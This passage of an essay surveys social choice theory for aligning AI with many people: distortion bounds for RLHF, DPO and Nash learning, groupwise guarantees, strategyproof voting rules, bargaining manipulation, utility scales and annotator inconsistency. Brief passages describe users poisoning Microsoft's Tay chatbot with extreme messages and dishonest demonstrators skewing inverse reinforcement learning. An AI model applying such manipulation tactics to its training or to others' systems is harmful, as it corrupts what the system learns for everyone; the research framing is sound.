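Since votes don't record strength of preference, voting can miss the option with the highest average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility can be lost this way. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with β times the user's own utilities as the scores. The larger β is, which they call the temperature, the more reliably people pick the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method delivers, given unlimited data. The table shows roughly how distortion grows when β is large.

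| Method | Free to leave the starting model | Kept close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least β, at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no bound at all |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. In this analysis it gives the same results as RLHF.

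If each user supplies one comparison, no method can do better than Nash learning in the worst case. Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose, for example, that people pick an answer they value at 0 over one they value at 1 only 1% of the time, which makes β about 4.6. About 19% of users value answer a at 1 and everything else at 0, and the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority nearly always votes for a, while the majority votes against it only about 61% of the time because the difference in value is small. Every pair of answers therefore splits the vote evenly, so the votes don't distinguish a from the others, although its average utility is 0.19 and every other answer's is 0.08. If there are many answers, the agent will almost certainly miss a and get less than half of the possible utility.

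The exact worst case for Nash learning is (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)), which is about 2.34 here. The proof uses the fact that the equilibrium policy doesn't lose on average to any rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that win rates can differ only so much from differences in average utility, so a policy that doesn't lose to the best one can't be much worse. For RLHF they need to apply this argument twice, once for each of two steps, so their bound is the square of 2.34, about 5.5.

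The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model gives. Suppose 96% of users value answer c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 4% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve c. Against c, b wins about 4.9% of the time and a wins about 4.6%, so b gets the higher reward. If the starting model rarely gives c and has to stay close to its old behaviour, RLHF will choose b over a, even though a's average utility is 0.21 and b's is 0.04. Such examples get exponentially worse as β grows, and if developers choose which pairs to compare in a correlated way, the ratio is unbounded.

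These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that deployed models come near them. Gölz and colleagues also do not settle how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. They know only that the distortion can reach about β in that case. Still, the comparison between methods clearly favours Nash learning. It also matters for leaderboards, because Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting the same kind of scores to users' comparisons.

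The guarantees still depend on some information about strength of preference, which is a problem for anyone who wants to ignore it on principle. They hold because people's choices are noisy, and people who barely care choose almost at random. If everyone always picked their favourite, β would be infinite and the bound would be useless.

### Guarantees for each group

A model can do well on average while serving one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee for Nash learning to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. Their method lets the model treat users differently depending on their groups. If two equally large groups want opposite answers, any policy that treats everyone the same gives them an average of 1/2, but a model that can tell the groups apart can give everyone 1.

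Overlapping groups make this harder, since a woman over 60 belongs to two groups but gets one answer. With 20 groups, training separately for every combination could mean solving more than a million problems. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one lottery per group and mix the lotteries of each user's groups. After each comparison, they adjust the lotteries of that user's groups and their weights in the mixture. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups still need more.

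A test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups. Here a distortion of 1 means that a group does as well as it would under the best single lottery for its members.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 |
| Random choice of coffee | 1.12 |
| Nash learning on everyone together | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised satisfaction across the whole population, but it served the worst-served group less well than choosing a coffee at random. A second test used ratings of six answers that a language model produced while playing different people. The groupwise method scored 1.07 and Nash learning scored 1.36. Brodkey and colleagues call both studies exploratory, and they chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a sample of the data. The system also needs information about which groups a user belongs to,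 which many users may not want to share.

The method can't help when Ana, Ben and Cleo all have to live with the same decision, but the agent can still give each side's option a share of the probability. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that when 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, both RLHF and Nash learning (without a penalty) always give the majority's answer. They propose that each answer's probability be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best. They also limit how much any group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting its preferences.

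Exact proportionality would give W a probability of 2/3 and Y a probability of 1/3. But an agent that has only pooled comparisons can't work out these probabilities. Suppose the three rankings were W, X, Y, Z, then W, Y, X, Z, and then X, Y, Z, W. Every pair of options would split the vote the same way as now, but the third person's favourite would be X instead of Y. Kim and colleagues therefore find every set of first-choice shares that fits the comparisons and choose a policy that is roughly proportional for all of them. They can also shift the policy gradually towards the Condorcet winner, for developers who want to give majorities more say.

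### When the majority can ruin someone

W beats every rival two to one, so majority voting, the Copeland rule and Nash learning all choose it, which gives Cleo a utility of −10. Under the Borda count, her outcome depends on a tie-break. Even the proportional lottery gives her an expected utility of −5, well below her fallback.

Low distortion does not give protection. If we rescale the utilities in the table to fit between 0 and 1, by adding 10 to each and dividing by 30, W has the highest average. A rule that always picked W would therefore have a distortion of 1 here, the lowest possible value.

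The equal-weight sum also picks W, but it does so because Ana and Ben gain a lot. Voting would pick W even if W gave Ana 9.1 and Ben 8.1, only 0.1 more than X gives each of them, while Cleo lost 13. This is the most serious objection to deciding by votes alone.

Defenders of voting can reply that the agent has no way to check Cleo's −10. A rule that counts strength of preference gives everyone a reason to exaggerate, whereas a vote counts the same however strongly the voter claims to feel. Defenders can also argue that an agent makes many decisions, so someone who loses one vote may win the next. This works when majorities shift between questions. But if Ana and Ben agree about everything, Cleo will lose every time, and even if she could win later votes, they wouldn't help her if the first loss bankrupted her.

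A better answer is that people who believe in majority rule seldom want it to decide everything. Constitutions protect some rights from majority votes, and the agent can do the same by applying a floor or a proportional veto before anyone votes. Once this removes W, X beats Y by two to one and Z by three to nothing. X also wins the Borda count, with 5 points against 4 for Y and 0 for Z. Nash learning chooses X too, as does the Nash bargaining rule when choosing among single options.

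The agent doesn't even need utilities to apply a floor at the fallback, because Cleo's ranking already puts W below Z.

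## The incentive view: choose rules that give no one a reason to lie

A floor gives Cleo a reason to overstate her losses. Basing the floor on rankings still gives her a reason to lie, since she can get Y by falsely ranking X below Z. Supporters of the incentive view therefore look for a strategyproof rule, one that never rewards a lie. Without one, they argue, the agent is being fair to reported preferences that people may not actually hold.

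### How each rule can be gamed

Most of the rules discussed so far reward some lie in the case of Ana, Ben and Cleo. In each row of this table, one person misreports and the other two are honest.

| Rule | Honest result | Misreport | New result | Liar's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | W | Cleo reports −40 for W | X | −10 → 3 |
| Nash rule, single options | X | Cleo claims a fallback of 2 | Y | 3 → 5 |
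| Maximin | Y | Ana divides her numbers by three | X | 6 → 9 |
| Borda count, ties go to W | W | Cleo ranks X first | X | −10 → 3 |

Under the Nash rule, Cleo's claim reduces her apparent gain to 1 under X and 3 under Y, so the products become 72 for X and 108 for Y. If the agent can use lotteries, the same claim cuts the probability of X from 86% to about 20%.

Ana's trick under maximin is harder to object to. Her new numbers describe the same preferences as the old ones, so she hasn't said anything false about what she wants. But she now looks worst off under Y, with 2, so the agent switches to X to help her.

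Under the Borda count, Ana can counter Cleo's lie by ranking X last. X then drops from 7 points to 5, and W wins again with 6. Cleo can't counter this, because the most she can do for Y is tie it with W, and ties go to W.

### Lying about risk

In bargaining, people can gain by misreporting their attitude to risk. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a pie, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. Alice's utility is her share. Bob's is the square root of his share, which makes him risk-averse, so he likes a certain quarter of the pie as much as an even chance of the whole. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains. If Bob's share is s, that product is (1 − s)√s, which is largest when s is 1/3. If Bob claims that his utility is also just his share, the product becomes (1 − s)s and he gets half. He also gains from this lie under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives him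 about 38% if he is honest and half if he isn't.

More generally, if Alice's utility is her share raised to the power a, and Bob's is his share raised to the power b, the Nash rule gives Alice a/(a + b) of the pie. Each therefore does better by claiming a higher power, whatever the other claims. If the agent doesn't believe anyone who claims to enjoy risk, the highest power they can claim is 1, so both claim it and split the pie equally. When the agent already knows how everyone ranks the outcomes, the best claim under the Nash rule is always the least risk-averse one the agent will accept. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) credits this general result to Kannai and to Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979).

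An equal split is hardly a disaster. Some people would call it fairer than the honest result, which makes Bob pay for disliking risk.

With several goods to divide, people can also misreport which goods they prefer, and no single claim is best against everything the other person might say. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) therefore studies Nash equilibria, in which neither person can gain by changing only their own claim, for a class of solutions that includes both the Nash rule and Kalai–Smorodinsky. For every solution in the class, one possible equilibrium outcome is the division Alice and Bob would reach in a market where they had equal budgets and bought what they truly liked best. If they settle on that outcome, it doesn't matter which of the two solutions the agent uses. But they may not, and Kıbrıs warns that the outcome after misreporting may not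 even be Pareto-optimal.

A liar can do more harm to an honest person than this. As *Lying in negotiations* points out, if Bob knows Alice's utilities and she reports them truthfully, he can pick the outcome he wants and claim utilities that make the rule choose it. Under the Nash rule, he can get any outcome that leaves both of them above the fallback, so Alice can't count on much more than her fallback. Bob did less damage in the pie example because the agent knew that he wanted more pie and would not believe that he enjoyed risk.

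### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975), in *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions*, independently proved a theorem about rules that meet three conditions:

- Each of finitely many voters submits a ranking, and may submit any ranking.
- The rule always picks a single option and never uses chance.
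- At least three options can win, given suitable ballots.

Any such rule that is strategyproof is a dictatorship: one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

One can derive this from Arrow's theorem, as Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* notes. We can ignore any options that never win.

First, if A wins and one voter then changes their ballot without moving anything from below A to above it, A must still win. Suppose B won instead. The voter's old ballot must rank A above B, or someone with those preferences would gain by submitting the new ballot. The new ballot must rank B above A, or someone with those preferences would gain by submitting the old one. But then B has moved from below A to above it, which we assumed didn't happen.

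It follows that an option wins if everyone ranks it first. If we start from ballots under which it wins, move it to the top of each, and rearrange the rest in any order, it still wins. It also follows that if A and B fill the top two places on every ballot, one of them wins. If another option C won, it would still win after everyone moved A to first place, but we have just shown that A would then win.

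Next, we build a group ranking. To compare A with B, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and see which wins. The result depends only on how each voter ranks A against B, so Arrow's independence condition holds. Unanimity also holds. If we move three options to the top in the same way, the winner also beats each of the other two one-on-one, so the group can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

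By Arrow's theorem, this group ranking has a dictator. The winner under the original ballots comes first in the group ranking, because it still wins when we move it and any one rival to the top of every ballot. So the winner is always the dictator's favourite.

Asking for scores or bids instead of rankings doesn't help. Gibbard's theorem covers any procedure that doesn't involve chance, whatever kind of moves people choose between. If more than two outcomes are possible, only a dictatorship always gives everyone a move that is best whatever the others do.

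The theorem doesn't establish how often people can gain by lying. Under the Copeland rule, for instance, nobody in our case gains by lying, since Ana and Ben get their favourite and Cleo can't outvote them. With some other sets of preferences, someone would gain.

### Rules that use chance

In a random dictatorship, the agent picks one principal at random and does what that person says they most want. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a principal's answer matters only if the agent picks them, and then they get the first choice they named.

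Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn voters' rankings, submitted without ties, into a lottery over the options. He called such a rule strategyproof only if honesty gives each voter the highest expected utility for every set of utilities that fits their ranking. He proved that every strategyproof rule amounts to drawing at random from simpler rules, each of which is either unilateral, meaning that only one fixed person's ballot counts, or duple, meaning that only two fixed options can ever win.

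In the proof, Gibbard considers what happens when one voter swaps two neighbouring options on their ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, the swap can move probability only between those two options. If it also raised the total probability of the voter's top three options, a voter who liked those three almost equally and cared little for the rest would make the swap dishonestly. Gibbard shows that the effect of a swap splits into two parts. One depends only on this voter's ranking and gives the unilateral rules. The other depends only on how everyone ranks the two options against each other and gives the duple rules.

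The table shows three strategyproof rules for Ana, Ben and Cleo. In the second, one of Gibbard's examples, the agent draws two options and holds a majority vote between them. In the third, it draws W, X or Y and adopts that option only if all three people prefer it to Z.

| Rule | Chances of W, X, Y, Z | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 2/3, 0, 1/3, 0 | 15.3 | 15.3 | −5 |
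| Majority vote on a random pair | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0 | 14 | 13.7 | −3.2 |
| Unanimous vote against Z | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Random dictatorship leaves Cleo at −5 on average, with a two in three chance of −10, so a rule can remove every reason to lie and still be dangerous. The unanimous vote never leaves anyone below the fallback, but it wastes a lot, since all three would be better off if Y were chosen for certain.

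This conflict extends beyond our example. Gibbard's paper includes a proof, which he credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, that a strategyproof rule for three or more options must be a random dictatorship, possibly with unequal chances, if it never chooses an option when everyone prefers some other one. Anyone who might be drawn could then pick an option that ruins someone else. So if people may have any ranking, no rule based on rankings can combine honesty, even this modest kind of efficiency, and a floor for everyone.

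Random dictatorship isn't fully efficient either. A lottery with a 61.3% chance of W and a 38.7% chance of X would leave Ana, Ben and Cleo each slightly better off, because it sometimes picks the compromise that nobody ranks first. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule that never chooses a lottery when everyone prefers another must make one fixed person the dictator.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that random dictatorship can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable welfare. This happens when most people have a weak preference and a few have a very strong one the other way. If 99 people each gain 1 from an option and one person loses 1,000, the agent still picks that option 99% of the time.

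In 1978 Gibbard extended his result to procedures in which people can make any kind of move, not just submit a ranking. Fickinger and colleagues apply this version to an agent that watches several people do a task, infers what each of them values, and then acts for all of them. If everyone always has a best demonstration, whatever the others do, the procedure is again a random draw between procedures in which only two outcomes are possible and procedures in which one person chooses from a fixed set of lotteries. The theorem covers only moves that remain best when a person's utilities change slightly, so it excludes moves that are best only by coincidence.

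### Menus

Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt a simple test for whether a rule is strategyproof from work by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. The others' reports determine each person's menu of possible results, and the person's own report only affects which of those results they get. The rule is strategyproof if and only if it always gives each person their favourite item from their own menu.

The largest-total rule fails. If Ana and Ben report honestly, Cleo can make any of the four options win by choosing what numbers to report, so all four are on her menu. But an honest report gets her W, the option she likes least. Under random dictatorship, the others' reports fix two thirds of the lottery, and Cleo's menu consists of the ways to fill the remaining third. An honest report fills it with Y, her favourite.

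The test is harder to use for designing rules, because a single result has to be each person's favourite from their own menu. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, nobody has found an explicit description of all the strategyproof rules for people who report utilities, even when they choose between lotteries over a short list of options. Designers therefore look for situations where they can rule out some preferences in advance.

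### Options on a line

Sometimes the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the agent can pick the median of their favourites.

Suppose three people want a shared assistant to spend at most £20, £50 and £90 a month. If the agent uses the median as the limit, it can spend £50. The person who wants £90 gains nothing by asking for £900, and asking for less than £50 would only lower the limit. If the agent used the average instead, that person could raise the limit from about £53 to the £90 they want by asking for £200. Conitzer and Walsh note in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that the median also always wins a majority vote against any other option.

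Ana, Ben and Cleo's preferences happen to be single-peaked if we order the options W, X, Y, Z. Their favourites are W, W and Y, so the median rule picks W. The rule is strategyproof and efficient, but the outcome is very bad for Cleo.

A generalised median rule can fix this. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* also covers these rules, which are commonly built by adding some fixed votes before taking the median. If the designer adds two votes for Z, the five votes are W, W, Y, Z and Z, and the median is Y. In effect, the agent starts at "no agreement" and moves along the line until the first person wants to stop. Cleo would lose by stopping it earlier or later than Y, and Ana and Ben can't push it further. Nobody ends up worse off than under the fallback, because the agent never goes past anyone's favourite.

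So honesty, efficiency and a floor are compatible when preferences are single-peaked, but it is hard to know whether they are. Someone who most wanted W but otherwise preferred no agreement to a compromise would not fit this pattern. As Conitzer and Walsh point out, the agent can't make people's preferences single-peaked, and if it rejects ballots that don't fit, it forces some people to lie. I expect preferences over spending limits or levels of caution to fit reasonably well, and preferences over the possible answers to an open question to fit badly.

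### Voting issue by issue

With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, so an agent can split a large decision into yes-or-no questions and hold a vote on each. This works if preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants on one question doesn't depend on the answers to the others. By a theorem in the Stanford chapter, if preferences are separable and every combination of answers must be possible, every strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance holds a separate vote on each question, though the majority required can differ between questions.

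Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the idea to AI models. They treat deployment as a long series of choices between two answers, and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answers. Each person's total utility is then the sum of their utilities from each choice, and the agent can settle each choice by a vote without giving anyone a reason to lie. They also show that standard RLHF approaches a rule of this kind as the noise in annotators' picks goes to zero, if the training questions match those the model will get in deployment.

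Honest votes on separate questions can still add up to a bad result for everyone. Suppose there are three proposals, and each leaves one person 5 points worse off and the other two 1 point better off, with a different loser each time. Every proposal passes two to one, and everyone ends up at 1 + 1 − 5 = −3, whereas rejecting all three would have left them at 0. Preferences also often aren't separable, meaning that what someone wants on one question depends on the outcome of another. The Stanford chapter gives the example of annotators who judge answers on both helpfulness and harmlessness, when a very helpful answer may carry some unavoidable risk of harm.

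### Do people know enough to lie?

Rules that remove the reason to lie may not be necessary. To benefit from her lie under the Borda count, Cleo has to know roughly how Ana and Ben will vote, and most people who use a shared system don't know this about each other. *Lying in negotiations* suggests that hidden utilities and large numbers of participants make lying harder, but it doesn't prove how much harder.

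People can tell some lies without knowing anything about the others, though the point is fair for the Borda count. Under the largest-total rule, Cleo can never lose by reporting a lower number for W, the option she likes least. Bob can pose as risk-neutral without knowing anything about Alice. Fickinger and colleagues also give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, users had taught it to make racist comments by feeding it extreme messages. These users knew that Tay was learning from them, and presumably didn't need to know much more.

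If only some people know how to lie, the rule favours them. Conitzer and Walsh list this among the harms of strategic voting, together with the effort people waste on it. They also describe how an option that nearly everyone likes can lose, without anyone finding out how popular it was, because each voter expects it to do badly and votes for something else.

If a rule gives good results when everyone lies skilfully, the designer can usually get the same results without anyone having to lie. People report honestly, and the agent works out the best strategic report for each of them and applies the original rule to those reports. Economists call this the revelation principle, and it weakens the case for accepting lies and judging rules only by their results. Honesty is then each person's best choice on average, given what they believe about the others, which is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness.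 Conitzer and Walsh note that the argument assumes people have unlimited computing power, and that some rules that reward lying do better when people can't work out how to lie well.

A strategyproof rule also doesn't guarantee honest reports. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes people who kept shading their bids even when honesty was strictly the best strategy. People need to understand that lying won't help them, and random dictatorship is much easier to explain than a generalised median.

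### Can computing a lie be too hard?

Even someone who knows every other ballot has to work out which lie to tell. This problem is NP-hard for some voting rules, such as the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. NP-hard means that probably no method solves every case quickly as the number of options grows. Under the Borda count, a lone voter can easily find the best lie by putting the desired winner first, then filling each lower place with any option that won't overtake it, but the problem is NP-hard for two voters working together.

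I don't think a designer should rely on this. With four options there are only 24 possible ballots, so Cleo can try them all. NP-hardness also describes the worst cases, which a liar may never meet. Conitzer and Walsh describe a method for the single transferable vote whose running time grows by a factor of at most about 1.62 with each extra option. In Walsh's experiments, it often found a successful lie quickly, even with hundreds of options.

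Fickinger and colleagues found that a common method of learning from demonstrations offers even less protection. The method looks for values that would produce the same average behaviour as the demonstrations. A dishonest person can therefore work out which demonstration would pull the average towards what they want, typically one that exaggerates how much they like something. They show that this calculation takes at most polynomial time, and in a small grid world it took very little time. They looked for protection instead in demonstrations that have real consequences for the people who give them.

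## Can one person's gain be measured against another's?

Even when Ana, Ben and Cleo report honestly, an agent that adds up their utilities has to decide how much a point of Cleo's is worth in points of Ana's. Multiplying all of Cleo's utilities by ten changes the option with the largest total from W to Y, which helps her. It also changes the maximin choice among single options from Y to X, which hurts her. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky choices stay the same, and so does every vote.

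Utility theory proves that numbers can represent one person's preferences, but as *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) points out, it doesn't show that anyone can compare those numbers between people. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers who want AI systems to add up preferences often appeal to Harsanyi's theorem. However, that theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person's preferences should get.

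### Proposed common scales

One proposal is equal range, which gives everyone's utilities the same maximum and minimum. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recommends this as a fair way to resolve disagreements. Ana's and Ben's utilities run from 0 to 20 and Cleo's from −10 to 5, so one point for Cleo counts as much as 20/15, or about 1.33, points for Ana or Ben. The totals are then 2.00 for W, 1.72 for X and 1.60 for Y, so the agent picks W.

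Equal range favours people who have little at stake, because it gives someone who mildly prefers one meeting room the same range as a wheelchair user who can enter only one. Its weights also depend on options that nobody wants. If someone adds an option that would leave Cleo at −90, her range grows to 95 and her weight falls from 1.33 to about 0.21.

Another proposal, equal variance, divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options. Cleo's weight is then about 1.26, and the agent again picks W. This scale favours people who care about one thing. Suppose Alice wants exactly one of 100 options and Bob likes half of them equally. After scaling, Alice's favourite is about 10 points above the rest, while Bob's favourites are only 2 points above the rest. The philosophers MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued for equal variance in 2020 by showing that it gives everyone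 the same chance of changing the result, under rather strong assumptions of ignorance about what people want.

The agent could also use an outside standard of need, such as health or housing. If W would bankrupt Cleo and merely buy Ana and Ben a better office, Cleo's weight should presumably be well above the 1.77 at which W stops winning. Such a standard favours people whose needs show up in the chosen measure. It also overrides people's own priorities, since someone who would risk their savings to make a film gets the same protection as someone who wouldn't.

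Developers who average preferences must choose a scale, even if they treat the choice as technical. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of an outcome, scales every list to length one, and averages the lists. This scaling stops anyone from gaining influence by using bigger numbers, but it also means a person who cares desperately counts the same as one who hardly cares. A list's length also depends on the units of the features, so measuring one feature in months instead of years could change how much each person counts.

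### Does the scale hide the real decision?

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies compromises between agents who cannot communicate, and argues against choosing a compromise by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and maximising the sum. Every efficient compromise maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so whoever sets the scale largely decides the compromise without having to defend it. In one example, two players' utilities already have equal variance, and both players get 0 if they don't cooperate. The outcome with the largest total gives one player 3 and the other −1, so the second player would do better to refuse. Treutlein would rather choose the compromise directly, with a bargaining rule, and work out the weights afterwards.

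Equal range and equal variance both leave Cleo at −10. Their defenders can add a floor that rules out W. If the agent removes W before it calculates the scales, both lead it to choose X. This protects Cleo from the loss, but someone still has to decide which options count towards the range or the variance, and that decision changes her weight.

### What happens if we refuse to compare

Suppose that Alice will die without the only dose of a medicine and that Bob has a headache. If Alice gets the dose with probability p, the product of their expected gains is p(1 − p) times a constant that depends on how large each gain is. Whatever the constant, the product is largest when p is 1/2, so under the Nash rule a coin toss decides who gets the dose. A vote between the two ends in a tie.

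Anyone who finds this absurd believes that we can compare at least some gains between people. But people usually defend the axiom of scale invariance by assuming that such comparisons are impossible, as *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) notes.

Defenders of the Nash rule can reply that the example leaves out everything else the two might want. Suppose the agent also has a concert ticket. Alice values the dose at 100 and the ticket at 1, while Bob values the dose at 1 and the ticket at 2. The Nash rule now gives Alice the dose for certain and Bob the ticket, whatever units either of them uses. This result depends only on the fact that Alice would give up the ticket for the dose and Bob wouldn't. This is a good reason to bargain over many issues at once, but it helps Alice only if the agent has something else that Bob wants.

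*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* answers sceptics more bluntly, arguing that an AI system that cannot combine people's values can serve only one person and would make that person a dictator. But the Nash rule and voting both combine values without a common scale, so the argument shows only that we need some rule for combining them.

### What people's choices reveal

Alamdari and colleagues point out that watching what people do can't reveal the zero or the unit of their utilities. Comparisons between answers seem to reveal more, including how strong a preference is, because under the Bradley–Terry model people pick an answer more consistently the more strongly they prefer it.

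Using this as a common scale assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If Cleo clicks carelessly, she will appear to care less than Ana about everything.

If we accept that assumption, weighted sums suit the data better than the Nash rule, because people's picks still don't show where zero lies on each person's utility scale. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study rules that score each answer using only the utilities people assign to it. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums give the same ranking wherever the zeros lie, which excludes both maximin and the Nash rule. A developer can still use the Nash rule by also asking people to compare each option with the fallback. To use maximin, the developer would still need to know how well off each person is at the fallback.

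Collecting one comparison from each person doesn't reveal average utility, however many people take part. In both of these populations, everyone chooses between answers A and B according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Population | Preferences | A's average lead over B | Share of picks for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | Everyone prefers A by 0.10 | +0.10 | 52.6% |
| Divided | 70% prefer A by 1, 30% prefer B by 3 | −0.20 | 52.6% |

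A is better on average in the united population and worse in the divided one, but the data look identical. People who prefer B by 3 already pick it 95% of the time, so even if they preferred it by 30, A would still get 51% of the picks, although its average utility would be 8.3 below B's. Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever there are at least two types of user and the chance of picking an answer changes smoothly with utility.

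### What the sign estimator recovers

For some populations, anonymous picks do show which answer has the higher average utility. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Suppose A and B have equal average utility. Then for everyone who prefers A by some amount, someone else prefers B by the same amount, and their chances of picking A add up to 1. A therefore wins exactly half of the picks. Raising A's utility for everyone makes everyone more likely to pick it, so A wins more than half of the picks exactly when its average utility is higher.

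Standard reward training doesn't use this fact. Aouad and colleagues show that, when the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, this training gives less weight to people whose choices are more predictable. Their sign estimator is instead fitted so that the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one in as many comparisons as possible.

With unlimited data, it recovers the ranking of the answers by average utility. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, it also recovers how much the features matter on average relative to one another, but not how strongly people care overall. The guaranteed limit on the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving that limit takes eight times as many comparisons.

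The result depends heavily on symmetry. The divided population isn't symmetric. A wins 52.6% of the picks there, so the sign estimator would wrongly rank A above B.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 people simulated by a language model from summaries of real people's survey answers. The simulated preferences weren't symmetric, but the method still did better than standard training. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from about 12% to 8%. The method also beat one that tracks who made each comparison and sorts people into groups. These results are encouraging, but 41° is still a large error, and the "true" preferences were a language model's guesses about what survey respondents would want.

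### Asking the same person again

If we ask everyone to choose between A and B twice, and they choose afresh each time, people in the united population give the same answer both times about 50% of the time, and people in the divided one about 70%. So two answers per person can distinguish populations that look identical with one. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much preferences vary, and then approximately correct the training for it.

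Developers can do better if they can get an answer from every type of user on every question. For one person, the probability of picking A divided by the probability of picking B is e^d, where d is how much they prefer A to B. Multiplying these ratios across a panel shows that the probability that everyone picks A divided by the probability that everyone picks B is e raised to the sum of the panel's d values. The answer that panels unanimously pick more often is therefore the one with the higher total preference.

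In a panel of ten from the divided population, seven people prefer A by 1 and three prefer B by 3. A's total advantage is 7 − 9 = −2, so the panel is about seven times as likely to agree unanimously on B as on A. But only about one such panel in 10,000 would agree unanimously on either option.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is hard to avoid. With more than three types of user, any training method that learns the best policy directly from such data, without fitting rewards first, must throw away every comparison on which the types disagree. They suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, which uses all the data but takes more computing power and storage. In a test with three simulated types who liked long, short and medium answers, a standard reward model agreed with the true average in 89.6% of cases, while one trained only on unanimous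 answers agreed in 93.9%.

Response times can also help measure preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence for each option and decides once the evidence reaches a boundary. Strong preferences tend to produce fast decisions, so choices and times together can reveal the average preference of an anonymous group. The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, or is equally cautious. Without that assumption, a careful person with a strong preference could take as long to decide as a hasty person with a weak one, so this method also relies on a comparison between people.

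### Do annotators have preferences to compare?

All these methods assume that people have preferences to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations don't reflect a preference, especially on questions about values. Survey researchers found decades ago that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, and answer differently when asked again months later. People also form opinions on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind.

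Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such behaviour in two datasets of ratings out of 100. In PRISM, annotators gave ratings at least 15 points apart to 136 of 683 pairs of very similar exchanges. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7% of the ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

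The researchers also classified 44 cases in which someone had given the same exchange two ratings at least 15 points apart, and concluded that 57% of them reflected no attitude. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so we can't infer that 57% of all annotations reflect no attitude. The classification also depends partly on the topic. The researchers counted a large swing on a greeting as a non-attitude, reasoning that a greeting gives people nothing to have a view about.

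Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' errors lean one way, which challenges the usual answer that random errors cancel out over many annotators. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the gap in ratings may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

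People can have a preference and still answer inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Their consistency was low where they had called an answer only slightly better. In the divided population, everyone has fixed preferences but repeats their choice only about 70% of the time. A figure like 68% is therefore compatible with real preferences, many of them weak. To tell weak preferences from absent ones, researchers would have to ask the same people many times, in different words, and check whether they still tend to favour the same answer.

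### What evidence could settle

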